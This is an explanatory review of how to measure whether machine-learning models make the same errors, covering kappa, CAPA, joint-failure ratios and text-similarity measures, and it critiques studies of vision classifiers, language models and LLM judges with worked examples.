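Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 10 of 100 images, and five of those errors are on the same images. The classifiers are both right or both wrong on 90 images, so their observed agreement is 0.90. The agreement expected by chance is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by its maximum possible value, which gives 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If the classifiers shared no errors, they would still agree on 80 images, but kappa would be −0.11. Kappa is 0 if they share one error, which is the average for independent models, and 1 if they share all ten. Kappa ignores which wrong answer each model gives, but a later measure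 called CAPA takes this into account.

Before error consistency was introduced as a measure, there was evidence that image classifiers agree more often than chance predicts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the test images, compared with 62 percent if their errors had been independent. The paper uses this similarity to explain why years of reusing the same test set hadn't produced many models that did well on it by luck, since models with similar errors amount to fewer separate attempts.

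They also examined 20 networks from an automatic search for good designs on CIFAR-10. The networks averaged 96.8 percent accuracy and agreed on 97.5 percent of images, a much higher rate than for the ImageNet models. At that accuracy, however, independent errors would give about 93.8 percent agreement. Putting the averages into the formula gives a kappa of about 0.6 for both groups.

### Networks compared with each other and with people

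Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet from 2012 and several residual networks. They used three sets of altered images: 1,280 that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. In an earlier experiment, ten people had seen each image for a fifth of a second and chosen one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. The researchers converted the networks' 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories.

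In *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021), the networks were very consistent with each other. The average kappa between networks was 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 on the three sets of images, higher in each case than the average between people. The highest kappa for any pair, 0.79, was between two networks of different designs, one with 121 layers and the other with 18.

Between networks and people, kappa was close to zero for the line drawings and the images with conflicting shape and texture, though it was higher for silhouettes. These are some of the scores for the conflicting images:

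| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.71 |
| Two people (average) | 0.33 |
| AlexNet and a person (average) | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 and a person (average) | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and a person (average) | 0.07 |

CORnet-S had much higher error consistency with ResNet-50, a standard residual network, than with humans. CORnet-S is a recurrent network modeled on the primate visual system, and it had a leading score on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely networks resemble the brain.

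Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. They don't claim that networks with a high kappa use the same strategy, because systems that work in different ways can still give the same output.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Most models failed on the same images as each other, even when their architectures and training objectives differed. But on sketches, a few models trained on far more data, including CLIP (400 million images) and SWSL (940 million), were more consistent with people than with standard models.

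On average across all 17 sets, people were still more consistent with each other than any model was with them. More training data and higher accuracy weren't enough by themselves to make a model's errors match people's. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them.

The gap hadn't closed four years later. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between vision models and people on a newer set of altered images. People also differ from one another, so a kappa of 1 isn't a realistic target. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group visual elements, kappa between pairs of the ten observers averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81.

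### Unequal accuracies cap the score

If one model gets 90 of 100 inputs right and another gets 60, they must disagree on at least 30. Agreement is highest when the weaker model also fails on all ten inputs that the better one gets wrong. The observed agreement is then 0.70 and the expected agreement is 0.54 + 0.04, or 0.58, so kappa is 0.12/0.42. The largest possible score for this pair is therefore 0.29, even though they share every error of the better model. In general, if p₁ is the higher accuracy,

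largest κ = 2p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂)

Kappa can equal 1 only when the two models have equal accuracy. It is 0 if one model is perfect and the other isn't, and undefined if both are perfect.

The cap matters a lot for the comparison with people because the networks were much less accurate on the altered images. The table shows the formula's results for the average accuracies in the 2020 experiment.

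| Images | People's accuracy (%) | Networks' accuracy (%) | Largest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting shape and texture | 78 | 18 | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 87 | 23 | 0.08 |
| Silhouettes | 75 | 45 | 0.42 |

On the first two sets, a typical network could hardly have scored above 0.1 with a typical person, whatever its strategy. ResNet-50's score of 0.07 on the conflicting images is more than half of the maximum possible. The maximum was higher on silhouettes, where networks also scored higher with people and better ImageNet models scored higher than worse ones. The near-zero scores therefore mostly reflect the difference in accuracy between networks and people, which is a real difference in behavior but gives little evidence about whether they found the same images hard.

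*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes the low scores at least partly to unequal accuracy. In the 2020 experiment, the gap was also large on ordinary photographs, where people and networks were both about 96 percent accurate. But only two people took part in that test, and there were few errors to compare.

In the 2021 results, people were more accurate than the models on five of the 17 sets, and on those five a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its consistency with people. The cap alone would produce some of that relationship, because it rises as a model's accuracy approaches people's. On the other 12 sets, where models could be more accurate than people, more accurate models weren't more consistent with them.

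Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, plotted the accuracies behind these comparisons and found that they were closer between two people than between a person and a model. Higher scores between people were therefore to be expected from the accuracies alone.

One way to interpret kappa is to imagine that a second model copies the first model's result, right or wrong, on a random share of inputs and is otherwise independent with the same accuracy. Kappa then equals the share of inputs on which it copies. For example, a model that copied 44 percent of another's results would have a kappa of 0.44, though real models can reach that score without any copying.

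If the accuracies differ, kappa is the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies. The factor is 1 when the model being copied is right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore advise researchers who compare several models with people to choose images that people get right about half the time. Otherwise a model may seem less similar to people only because it is more accurate.

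### Small test sets give wide intervals

Kappa depends heavily on a few errors when the models are accurate. In the example with 100 images, kappa would fall from 0.44 to 0.22 if the two models shared three errors instead of five.

Early studies often reported kappa for a model and a person without a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Draw n inputs at random from the n in the test, allowing repeats, and keep both models' results for each.
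2. Compute kappa on this new sample.
3. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores.

For the 100 images, this gives an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so the test can barely distinguish weak consistency from strong. With 1,000 images and the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.35 to 0.54. Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 inputs per model and accuracies around 75 percent, and no higher than 90 percent. In their simulations, intervals with 400 inputs were still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference the 2021 study found between people and models. The bootstrap also tends to give scores that are too low when there are few inputs and accuracy is close to 0 or 100 percent. Some of its samples contain no errors by one of the models, which makes kappa 0.

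They then computed intervals for the 52 models from 2021. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models, and CLIP was still the most human-like model. Every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking, but the ranking as a whole was fairly stable. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original order and the order in each new sample was 0.88, which means that about 94 percent of pairs of models kept their order on average.

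The uncertainty is larger on Brain-Score, which uses the same human data. CLIP came first again, but any other model in the top ten could have been second. This result is less direct because the benchmark doesn't store models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues simulated them using their copying model and an assumed accuracy for each model.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Kappa corrects for how many errors each model makes, but not for some inputs being harder than others. Suppose every model gets 70 of 100 images right and the same 10 wrong, and guesses independently on the remaining 20 with an even chance of being right. Each model's accuracy is 80 percent on average. Two such models agree on the 80 images with fixed results and on about half of the other 20, or about 90 in total. The agreement expected from their accuracies alone is 0.68, so kappa is about 0.22/0.32, or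 0.69. On the 20 uncertain images alone, kappa is about 0 because the guesses are independent.

*More Accurate, Less Human* therefore describes kappa as a measure of whether two observers find the same inputs difficult. It rewrites the formula as

κ = 2 × covariance / (1 − expected)

For two models, the covariance is the share of inputs that both get right, minus the product of their accuracies. In the first example it is 0.85 − 0.81, or 0.04, which again gives a kappa of 0.44. Anything that makes some inputs harder than others for both models raises the covariance, whether it is a blurred photograph, a wrong label or a strategy that only those two models share.

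Real test sets contain many inputs that every network gets right or every network gets wrong. Meding and colleagues trained variants of an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet, changing one thing at a time, such as the random seed, the learning rate, the order of the training images or the architecture. Kappa with the original network was about 0.7 in every case. Changing the architecture made hardly any more difference than allowing tiny random variations in the hardware's arithmetic. Across 13 networks, 48.2 percent of the test images were classified correctly by every network and 14.3 percent by none.

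The pattern was similar for 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision Transformer, CLIP and a network that uses only small patches of each image. On 46.0 percent of the images, at least 10 of the 11 models were right, and on 11.5 percent at least 10 were wrong. Mania and colleagues had found similar agreement among their 66 classifiers. On 27.8 percent of the images all 66 were right, and on 4.7 percent all were wrong.

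Wrong labels explain only a small part of this. In a follow-up experiment, people reported that the images all models got wrong were more likely to show several kinds of object, lack a clear main subject or present the object in an unusual way. When shown one image that the models got right and one that they got wrong, people could also tell which was which 81 percent of the time.

Meding and colleagues then removed the images on which all or nearly all the models agreed. Kappa fell sharply and was close to zero for many pairs of models. They conclude that the very easy and very hard images had hidden differences between the models.

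Part of that fall comes from the way Meding and colleagues chose the images. If a researcher removes every image on which two models agree, the two will disagree on all the rest, and kappa can be as low as −1. Using 11 or 13 models weakens this effect but doesn't eliminate it, because each pair's results still affected which images stayed. As they reply, two models could still agree on the remaining images, but the selection pushes kappa down. A cleaner test would use one group of models to find the images of medium difficulty and a different group to compute kappa on them.

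A shared bias toward certain answers can have the same effect as shared difficulty. If two networks answer "bird" too often, they will both tend to get birds right and other objects wrong. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* suggests that such biases account for the very high kappas between networks in the 2020 experiment. In its own comparison, which used recordings from monkeys' brains, the average kappa was 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between monkeys.

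## Whether language models choose the same wrong answers

Error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if one answers B and the other C. Multiple-choice tests allow a finer comparison, because every model chooses from the same list of options. Wrong-answer agreement looks only at the questions that both models get wrong:

wrong-answer agreement = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both models get wrong

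If two models both miss 20 questions and choose the same wrong option on 12 of them, the score is 0.6. Two models don't get a high score merely because both are accurate. Models that picked at random among the wrong options would score 1/3 on average with four options per question, and 1/9 with ten.

### How often errors coincide

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues computed this score for every pair of models on two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that includes closed models, has the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options.

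The average pair scored 0.42 on the Hugging Face data, where random choice would give 0.127, and 0.60 on HELM, where it would give 1/3. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5 percent of the HELM pairs scored above the random level.

A few pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97 percent of the time. One of them adds vision to a text model related to the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of all the questions, and they gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects these two models. Agreement that high suggests a common origin more than two separate training runs with similar results.

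They then fitted a regression to predict a pair's score from features of the two models. Having the same developer added 0.066 to the score on the Hugging Face data and 0.022 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, which they knew only for the Hugging Face models, added 0.076. Models of very different sizes agreed less. The table shows what the coefficients imply for accuracy when two models have different developers and architectures.

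| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| One above, one below | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Both one standard deviation below average | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even across developers. The HELM figures clearly support this. The effect is much smaller in the Hugging Face data. Two weak models there also agree slightly more than a weak and a strong one, so part of the effect comes from models having similar accuracy. The 60,726 Hugging Face pairs come from only 349 models, so the regression's tiny standard errors probably overstate its precision. Many of those models are fine-tuned versions of someone else's, so they aren't independently trained.

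The third dataset has no answer options. Twenty models rated how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. People had also rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations. The researchers subtracted these human ratings from each model's ratings and correlated the differences between models. The regression estimates a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair from different developers. Zero is too low a baseline for this correlation, because any error in a human rating enters both models' differences. If the human's error and the two models' own errors were independent and equally large, the correlation would be 0.5.

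### CAPA, term by term

Wrong-answer agreement ignores how often two models are wrong together and how confident they are. Chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, takes both into account. It has the same outer form as error consistency:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

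The observed agreement is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew an option at random according to its own probabilities:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over the options. If one model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01, or 0.49.

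The expected agreement is what two unrelated models would reach:

expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(m − 1)

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option over all questions, and m is the number of options. The product p̄₁p̄₂ is the chance that both models draw the correct option. The remaining term is the chance that both draw a wrong option, multiplied by the chance that they draw the same wrong option if all wrong options are equally likely.

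When only a model's chosen option is available, the researcher gives that option a probability of 1. CAPA then differs from error consistency only in how it treats shared errors, and the two measures are identical when each question has two options. In the earlier example, two models each missed 10 of 100 inputs and shared five errors, which gave an error consistency of 0.44. With four options per question, the expected agreement for CAPA is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 0.813. If the models choose the same wrong option all five times, the observed agreement is 0.90 and CAPA is 0.46. If they choose different wrong options all five times, the observed agreement is 0.85 and CAPA is 0.20. CAPA is still above zero because the models miss the same questions more often than they would by chance.

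Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can give two identical models a score of 0. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of three wrong ones on every question. When it is compared with an exact copy of itself, the observed and expected agreement are both 0.49 + 0.03, so CAPA is 0. The score is 0 because two answers drawn from the same uncertain model are unrelated in this case. A low CAPA can therefore mean that models are unsure rather than different. Unequal accuracies also limit the highest possible score, as they do for kappa.

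Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers, so the models in each comparison had similar accuracy. Average CAPA rose strongly with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues don't think difficulty explains the trend.

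### Models as judges of similar models

Shared errors matter in practice when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues treated a judge's own answers as the answer key and calculated how much this changed other models' apparent accuracy. The change has a simple form:

inflation = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share that only the graded model gets right

Suppose the judge is right on 80 percent of questions and the graded model on 60 percent. Both are wrong on 15 percent of questions, including 9 percent where they give the same wrong answer, and only the graded model is right on 5 percent. If the judge accepts every answer that matches its own, it accepts the 55 percent where both are right and the 9 percent where they share a wrong answer. The graded model then scores 64 percent, which is 4 points too high. On real data, judges overrated nearly all models weaker than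 themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

Goel and colleagues tested a more realistic arrangement with nine judges and 39 graded models. They used 8,707 questions that can be asked with or without answer options. They computed CAPA for each pair of judge and graded model from the multiple-choice answers, and the judges decided from their own knowledge whether the free-text answers were correct.

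The judges' scores correlated with CAPA at 0.84 on average. Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models should score well and also resemble accurate judges. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a large Llama model as 67 percent correct, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41 percent versus 51 percent).

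### Attractive wrong options

The random level of 1/3 assumes that a model that misses a question is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. Test writers try to make wrong options plausible, and some succeed better than others. If one wrong option attracts 80 percent of errors and the others 10 percent each, two models with no other connection choose the same one with probability

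0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66

That is higher than the average of 0.60 on HELM. CAPA has the same weakness, because its expected agreement also treats all wrong options alike. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem for both measures and add that more accurate models may prefer wrong options closer to the correct answer.

This alone could make agreement on errors rise with accuracy. Weak models that guess at random on many questions would agree on about a third of their shared errors, while strong models that miss only questions with a tempting wrong option would agree on two thirds, even if nothing else about them were more alike. Mistakes in the answer key have an even larger effect, since two perfect models would give the same "wrong" answer to every question with a faulty key. The check by Goel and colleagues on harder questions doesn't settle whether tempting options explain the trend,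 because a question can be hard without one option being especially tempting.

Whether a similarity measure should correct for popular wrong answers depends on what the researcher wants to know. When models agree on a wrong answer that most people also choose, the agreement is due more to the question than to the models. But if only language models tend to choose it, their agreement is the kind of similarity the measure should detect. People's answers to the same questions would help distinguish the two cases.

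Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate the pull from the other models in the study. They gave 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, questions from ten benchmarks and ran each question five times. For each pair of models, the calculation works as follows:

1. Match each of one model's five answers to a question with each of the other's, which gives 25 combinations. Among all combinations in which at least one answer is wrong, find the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. This is the observed agreement.
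2. For each question, collect the wrong answers of the 36 remaining models and calculate the probability that two of them, drawn at random, are the same.
3. Average that probability over the questions that both models in the pair missed at least once. The result, h, replaces the 1/3.
4. Calculate the expected agreement from h and the models' error rates e₁ and e₂:

expected = h × e₁e₂ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂)

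5. Rescale the excess over the expected agreement as in kappa.

Suppose the remaining models give 100 wrong answers to a question, of which 80 are B, 10 are C and 10 are D. Two of these answers picked at random match with probability (80 × 79 + 10 × 9 + 10 × 9) / (100 × 99), or 0.66. If h is also 0.66 over all questions, and the two models have error rates of 0.4 and 0.3, the expected agreement is 0.14. An observed agreement of 0.30 then gives a corrected score of 0.19. Using 1/3 instead of h would give a score of 0.25.

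One benchmark was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Tieman and Markou chose four pairs of models to illustrate the range on this benchmark, and the pairs' observed agreement was between 0.02 and 0.47. They show one question for each pair. The models agreed more than predicted from how attractive the wrong options were on two of these questions, and less than predicted on the other two.

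The corrected score averaged about 0.14 over the ten benchmarks, and it was about the same whether or not two models' free-text answers were close in meaning. The attractiveness of particular wrong options therefore doesn't explain all of the agreement. But the expected value still assumes that the two models miss questions independently, so the corrected score would be positive, as kappa would, if both models simply found the same questions hard. Because h comes from other language models, the correction also removes any preference for particular wrong options that all of them share. The score therefore shows whether two models are more alike than the rest of the group, not whether the whole group is alike.

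These raw scores aren't comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, because the denominator includes questions that only one model gets wrong. When Kim and colleagues used such a denominator on HELM, the score for a typical pair from different developers fell from 0.60 to 0.24. The choice matters less for ranking pairs. Tieman and Markou compared their corrected score with CAPA on eight benchmarks with fixed options and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98.

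### Preferred letters and newer models

Models may also agree because they favor the same letter when unsure. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and looked for groups of questions that they tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern after overall skill was a preference for some answer letters over others. This pattern moved with the letter when Ali rotated the options, and it depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Counting a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation removed the part of the pattern that came from guessing.

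A shuffling test can correct for models' preferences for certain answer letters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The test keeps each model's wrong letters but shuffles them among the questions that both models missed, then counts how often they match. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 significantly more often than the shuffled answers did (p = 0.003 and 0.005). The result for Claude Opus 4.7, based on only 12 shared errors, was not significant (p = 0.07). Shuffling also breaks the link between a question and its most tempting wrong option, so these results don't show whether the models matched because they are similar or because some wrong options are especially tempting.

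*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the highest figure, with models that fail a question choosing the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. It attributes this largely to attractive wrong options. It also reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, and attributes the gap to correlated errors. But a majority vote can also do worse than the best model because several weaker models can outvote it, even if their errors are unrelated.

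### Errors in numerical estimates

Questions with numerical answers avoid the problem of options, because a model can be wrong by any amount in either direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They define the error as

error = log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(true value)

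so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2, and one 100 times too low has an error of −2. Fifteen open models with between 3 and 72 billion weights answered 529 questions about 350 times each. The researchers averaged each model's errors on each question and correlated these averages for all 105 pairs of models.

The mean correlation was 0.83, but a few extreme questions inflated it. The true values ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and a question that every model gets wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude can dominate an ordinary correlation, just as an extreme input can dominate CKA. When the researchers correlated ranks, capped errors at five orders of magnitude, or left out the 43 questions with the most extreme answers, the correlation fell to between 0.64 and 0.67.

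All 15 models also overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so their answers shift toward about a million. This shared bias raises the correlation, since two models that answered "one million" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Removing a linear trend to account for the bias left correlations between 0.60 and 0.69, so it explains only a small part of the agreement. On a second set of 500 questions from a school science competition, the correlation was 0.69 before removing the trend and 0.58 after.

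For single answers instead of averages, the correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that N correlated ones are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.59, thirty answers from different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers. Models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than models from different families, whereas in the data of Kim and colleagues they were.

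Fortuna and Bertalanič say these correlations don't identify a cause. Similar training text, the wording of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would each produce them. An audit marked 5.5 percent of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' average errors by about 5 percent, so mistakes in the answer key aren't the main source of the correlations.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar figure for closed models forecasting future events. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. On yes-or-no questions, however, every forecaster's error depends partly on the outcome. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have the same error, either 0.5 or −0.5, on each question, so their errors would have a correlation of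 1 even though they shared no mistaken belief. The comparison with people is informative only if the human figures come from similar questions and use the same definition of error.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scores how far models' responses deviated from a standard on 62 tasks. Claude and Gemini deviated least, and their scores correlated at only 0.12 across the tasks, while the weaker models' scores correlated with each other at about 0.90. This goes against the trend of better models sharing more errors, but it is based on only one pair of models.

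### When every model fails

A person who applies to several companies, or a user who consults several models, is worst off when all of them fail at once. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this with a ratio, which can serve as a population failure ratio for any set of models:

ratio = observed share of cases that all systems fail / product of their failure rates

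If three systems each fail 10 percent of people and their failures are independent, all three would fail the same 0.1 percent of people. If the observed share is 2 percent, the ratio of observed to expected is 20. A ratio of 1 matches independence, and a ratio of 0 means that at least one system succeeds for each person.

Unlike kappa, the ratio has no fixed maximum. It can't exceed 2 for two systems that each fail half of the time, but it can reach 100 for two that each fail 1 percent of the time. A ratio of 5 may indicate weak overlap in one set of systems and be impossible in another. Cases that are hard for every system raise both the ratio and kappa.

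Bommasani and colleagues tested the ratio on prediction tasks with credit and census data. They trained two or three models either on the same examples or on separate examples from the same source. Accuracy was nearly identical either way, but the ratio was generally higher when the models shared examples. There were exceptions, partly because so few people are failed by every model that small changes in their number shift the ratio a lot.

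In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure reflects shared decisions, not only shared errors.

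Comparing models in pairs can't reveal how often all of them fail. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions, and so do models D, E and F:

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

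Every model misses two of the four questions, and any two models in the same group miss exactly one question together, as independence predicts, so kappa is 0 for all these pairs. Yet A, B and C all fail together on one question in four, while D, E and F never all fail together. Independence predicts that all three models in a group will fail together on one question in eight, so the ratio of observed to predicted joint failures is 2 for the first group and 0 for the second.

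Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed on the same problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Chen then calculated the rate expected from the pairwise results alone. The calculation assumed that each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on every problem and fails when the score is too low. Chen set the correlations between these scores to match how often each pair of models failed together. The predicted rate at which all the models would fail was 2.3 percent.

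The prediction depends heavily on how the correlation is calculated. Using the ordinary correlation between right and wrong marks in a simpler form of the model gave a prediction of only 0.16 percent, which would have made the observed rate look 32 times too high. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version. The remaining excess is about nine problems, so a few faulty answer keys, or correct answers that the automatic grader rejected, could explain much of it.

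Among 15 of the newer models, sharing a developer made only a modest difference. On a mix of standard benchmarks, the correlation in which questions models got right or wrong was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. On harder questions, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

Multiple choice can also hide joint failure. For each of 130 GPQA-Diamond questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. This is weak evidence that some model always knew the answer, because if all 52 guessed independently among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right. Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had a panel of five language models grade the written answers. Average accuracy then fell from 66 to 51 percent, and there were 10 questions that every model got wrong.

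## How much free-form answers overlap

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer options and no single right answer, so researchers have to compare the text of models' responses instead of counting shared choices. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared responses from more than 70 language models and found that the models often gave similar answers even to prompts that allow many different ones.

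### One hundred open-ended prompts

Jiang and colleagues filtered logs of real conversations with GPT-4 down to 26,070 open-ended requests and selected 100 as test prompts, including "Write a metaphor involving time" and "Name one meaning of life". Each model answered every prompt 50 times. It drew each token at random, in proportion to its probabilities, from the most likely tokens that together made up 90 percent of the total probability.

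The researchers scored the similarity of two answers by turning each into a vector with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In 79 percent of the combinations of model and prompt, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for the 25 models in the main results.

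Some answers were identical. Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" when asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help. Both models come from Alibaba, so they may share much of their training. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a collection of phone cases.

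Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each prompt and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about 8. If every model had its own distinctive answers, the count would be 1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. A count of 8 therefore means the models' answers overlap but remain partly distinguishable.

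### Shared words and shared sequences

The simplest way to score overlap is to count the word sequences that two answers have in common. Take three metaphors for time:

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| A | Time is a river that carries us all |
| B | Time is a thief that robs us all |
| C | The hours are a stream sweeping everyone along |

A and B each contain seven two-word sequences and share three of them ("time is", "is a" and "us all"), so their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. A and C share none, although they express nearly the same idea. Counting shared sequences detects copied phrases well, but it misses paraphrases and counts stock wording as similarity. Self-BLEU, a common measure of this kind, checks how many of an answer's word sequences also occur in the other answers.

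Tieman and Markou use file compression to find shared patterns of any length. If C(x) is the size of text x after compression, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance is

NCD = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If they have nothing in common, the joined text compresses to about 220 bytes and the distance is about 1. If shared patterns reduce that to 150 bytes, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or about 0.42.

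Two texts can also compress well together just because they use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer, recomputed the distances and removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled ones predicted. They applied the measure to 38 models' answers to the same 100 prompts. Pairs of models with a larger corrected distance shared somewhat fewer errors on separate benchmarks (a rank correlation of −0.15 after controlling for accuracy). Pairs with a larger embedding distance did not.

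### What embedding similarity misses

Embeddings can be used to identify paraphrases, but they also reflect everything else two texts share, including their topic. Suppose an embedding has one number for the topic and one for each of two ideas. An answer that compares time to a river might be (0.8, 0.6, 0), and one that compares time to a thief might be (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.64 even though the ideas are unrelated, because both answers are about time.

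Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well cosine detects a shared idea in real answers. They compared pairs of answers that had the same idea with pairs that had different ideas. The same-idea pair had the higher cosine 73 percent of the time (the median over 15 prompts), while chance would give 50 percent. They also cite research in which a few dimensions dominated the cosine between embeddings, just as a few high-variance directions can dominate CKA.

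Similarity scores also depend on the embedding model. For the same set of answers, Schaeffer and colleagues got an average within-model similarity of 0.805 with OpenAI's embeddings and 0.831 with Google's. A threshold such as 0.8 can therefore represent different degrees of similarity under different embedding models.

The Vendi score converts the similarities between n answers into an effective number of distinct answers. It equals exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the n-by-n table of cosines divided by n. The score is 1 if the answers are all identical and n if the cosine between every pair is 0. A shared topic lowers this score as well, because two answers with a cosine of 0.7 count as about 1.5 answers even if their ideas are entirely different. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) computes the score separately for each question, because pooling the questions would count differences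 between them as variety in the answers.

Different kinds of measure sometimes agree. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, with their instruction-tuned versions. Self-BLEU, an embedding-based measure and the Vendi score all rated the base models' text as more varied, so the difference is unlikely to come from a flaw in any one measure.

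### Grouping answers by meaning

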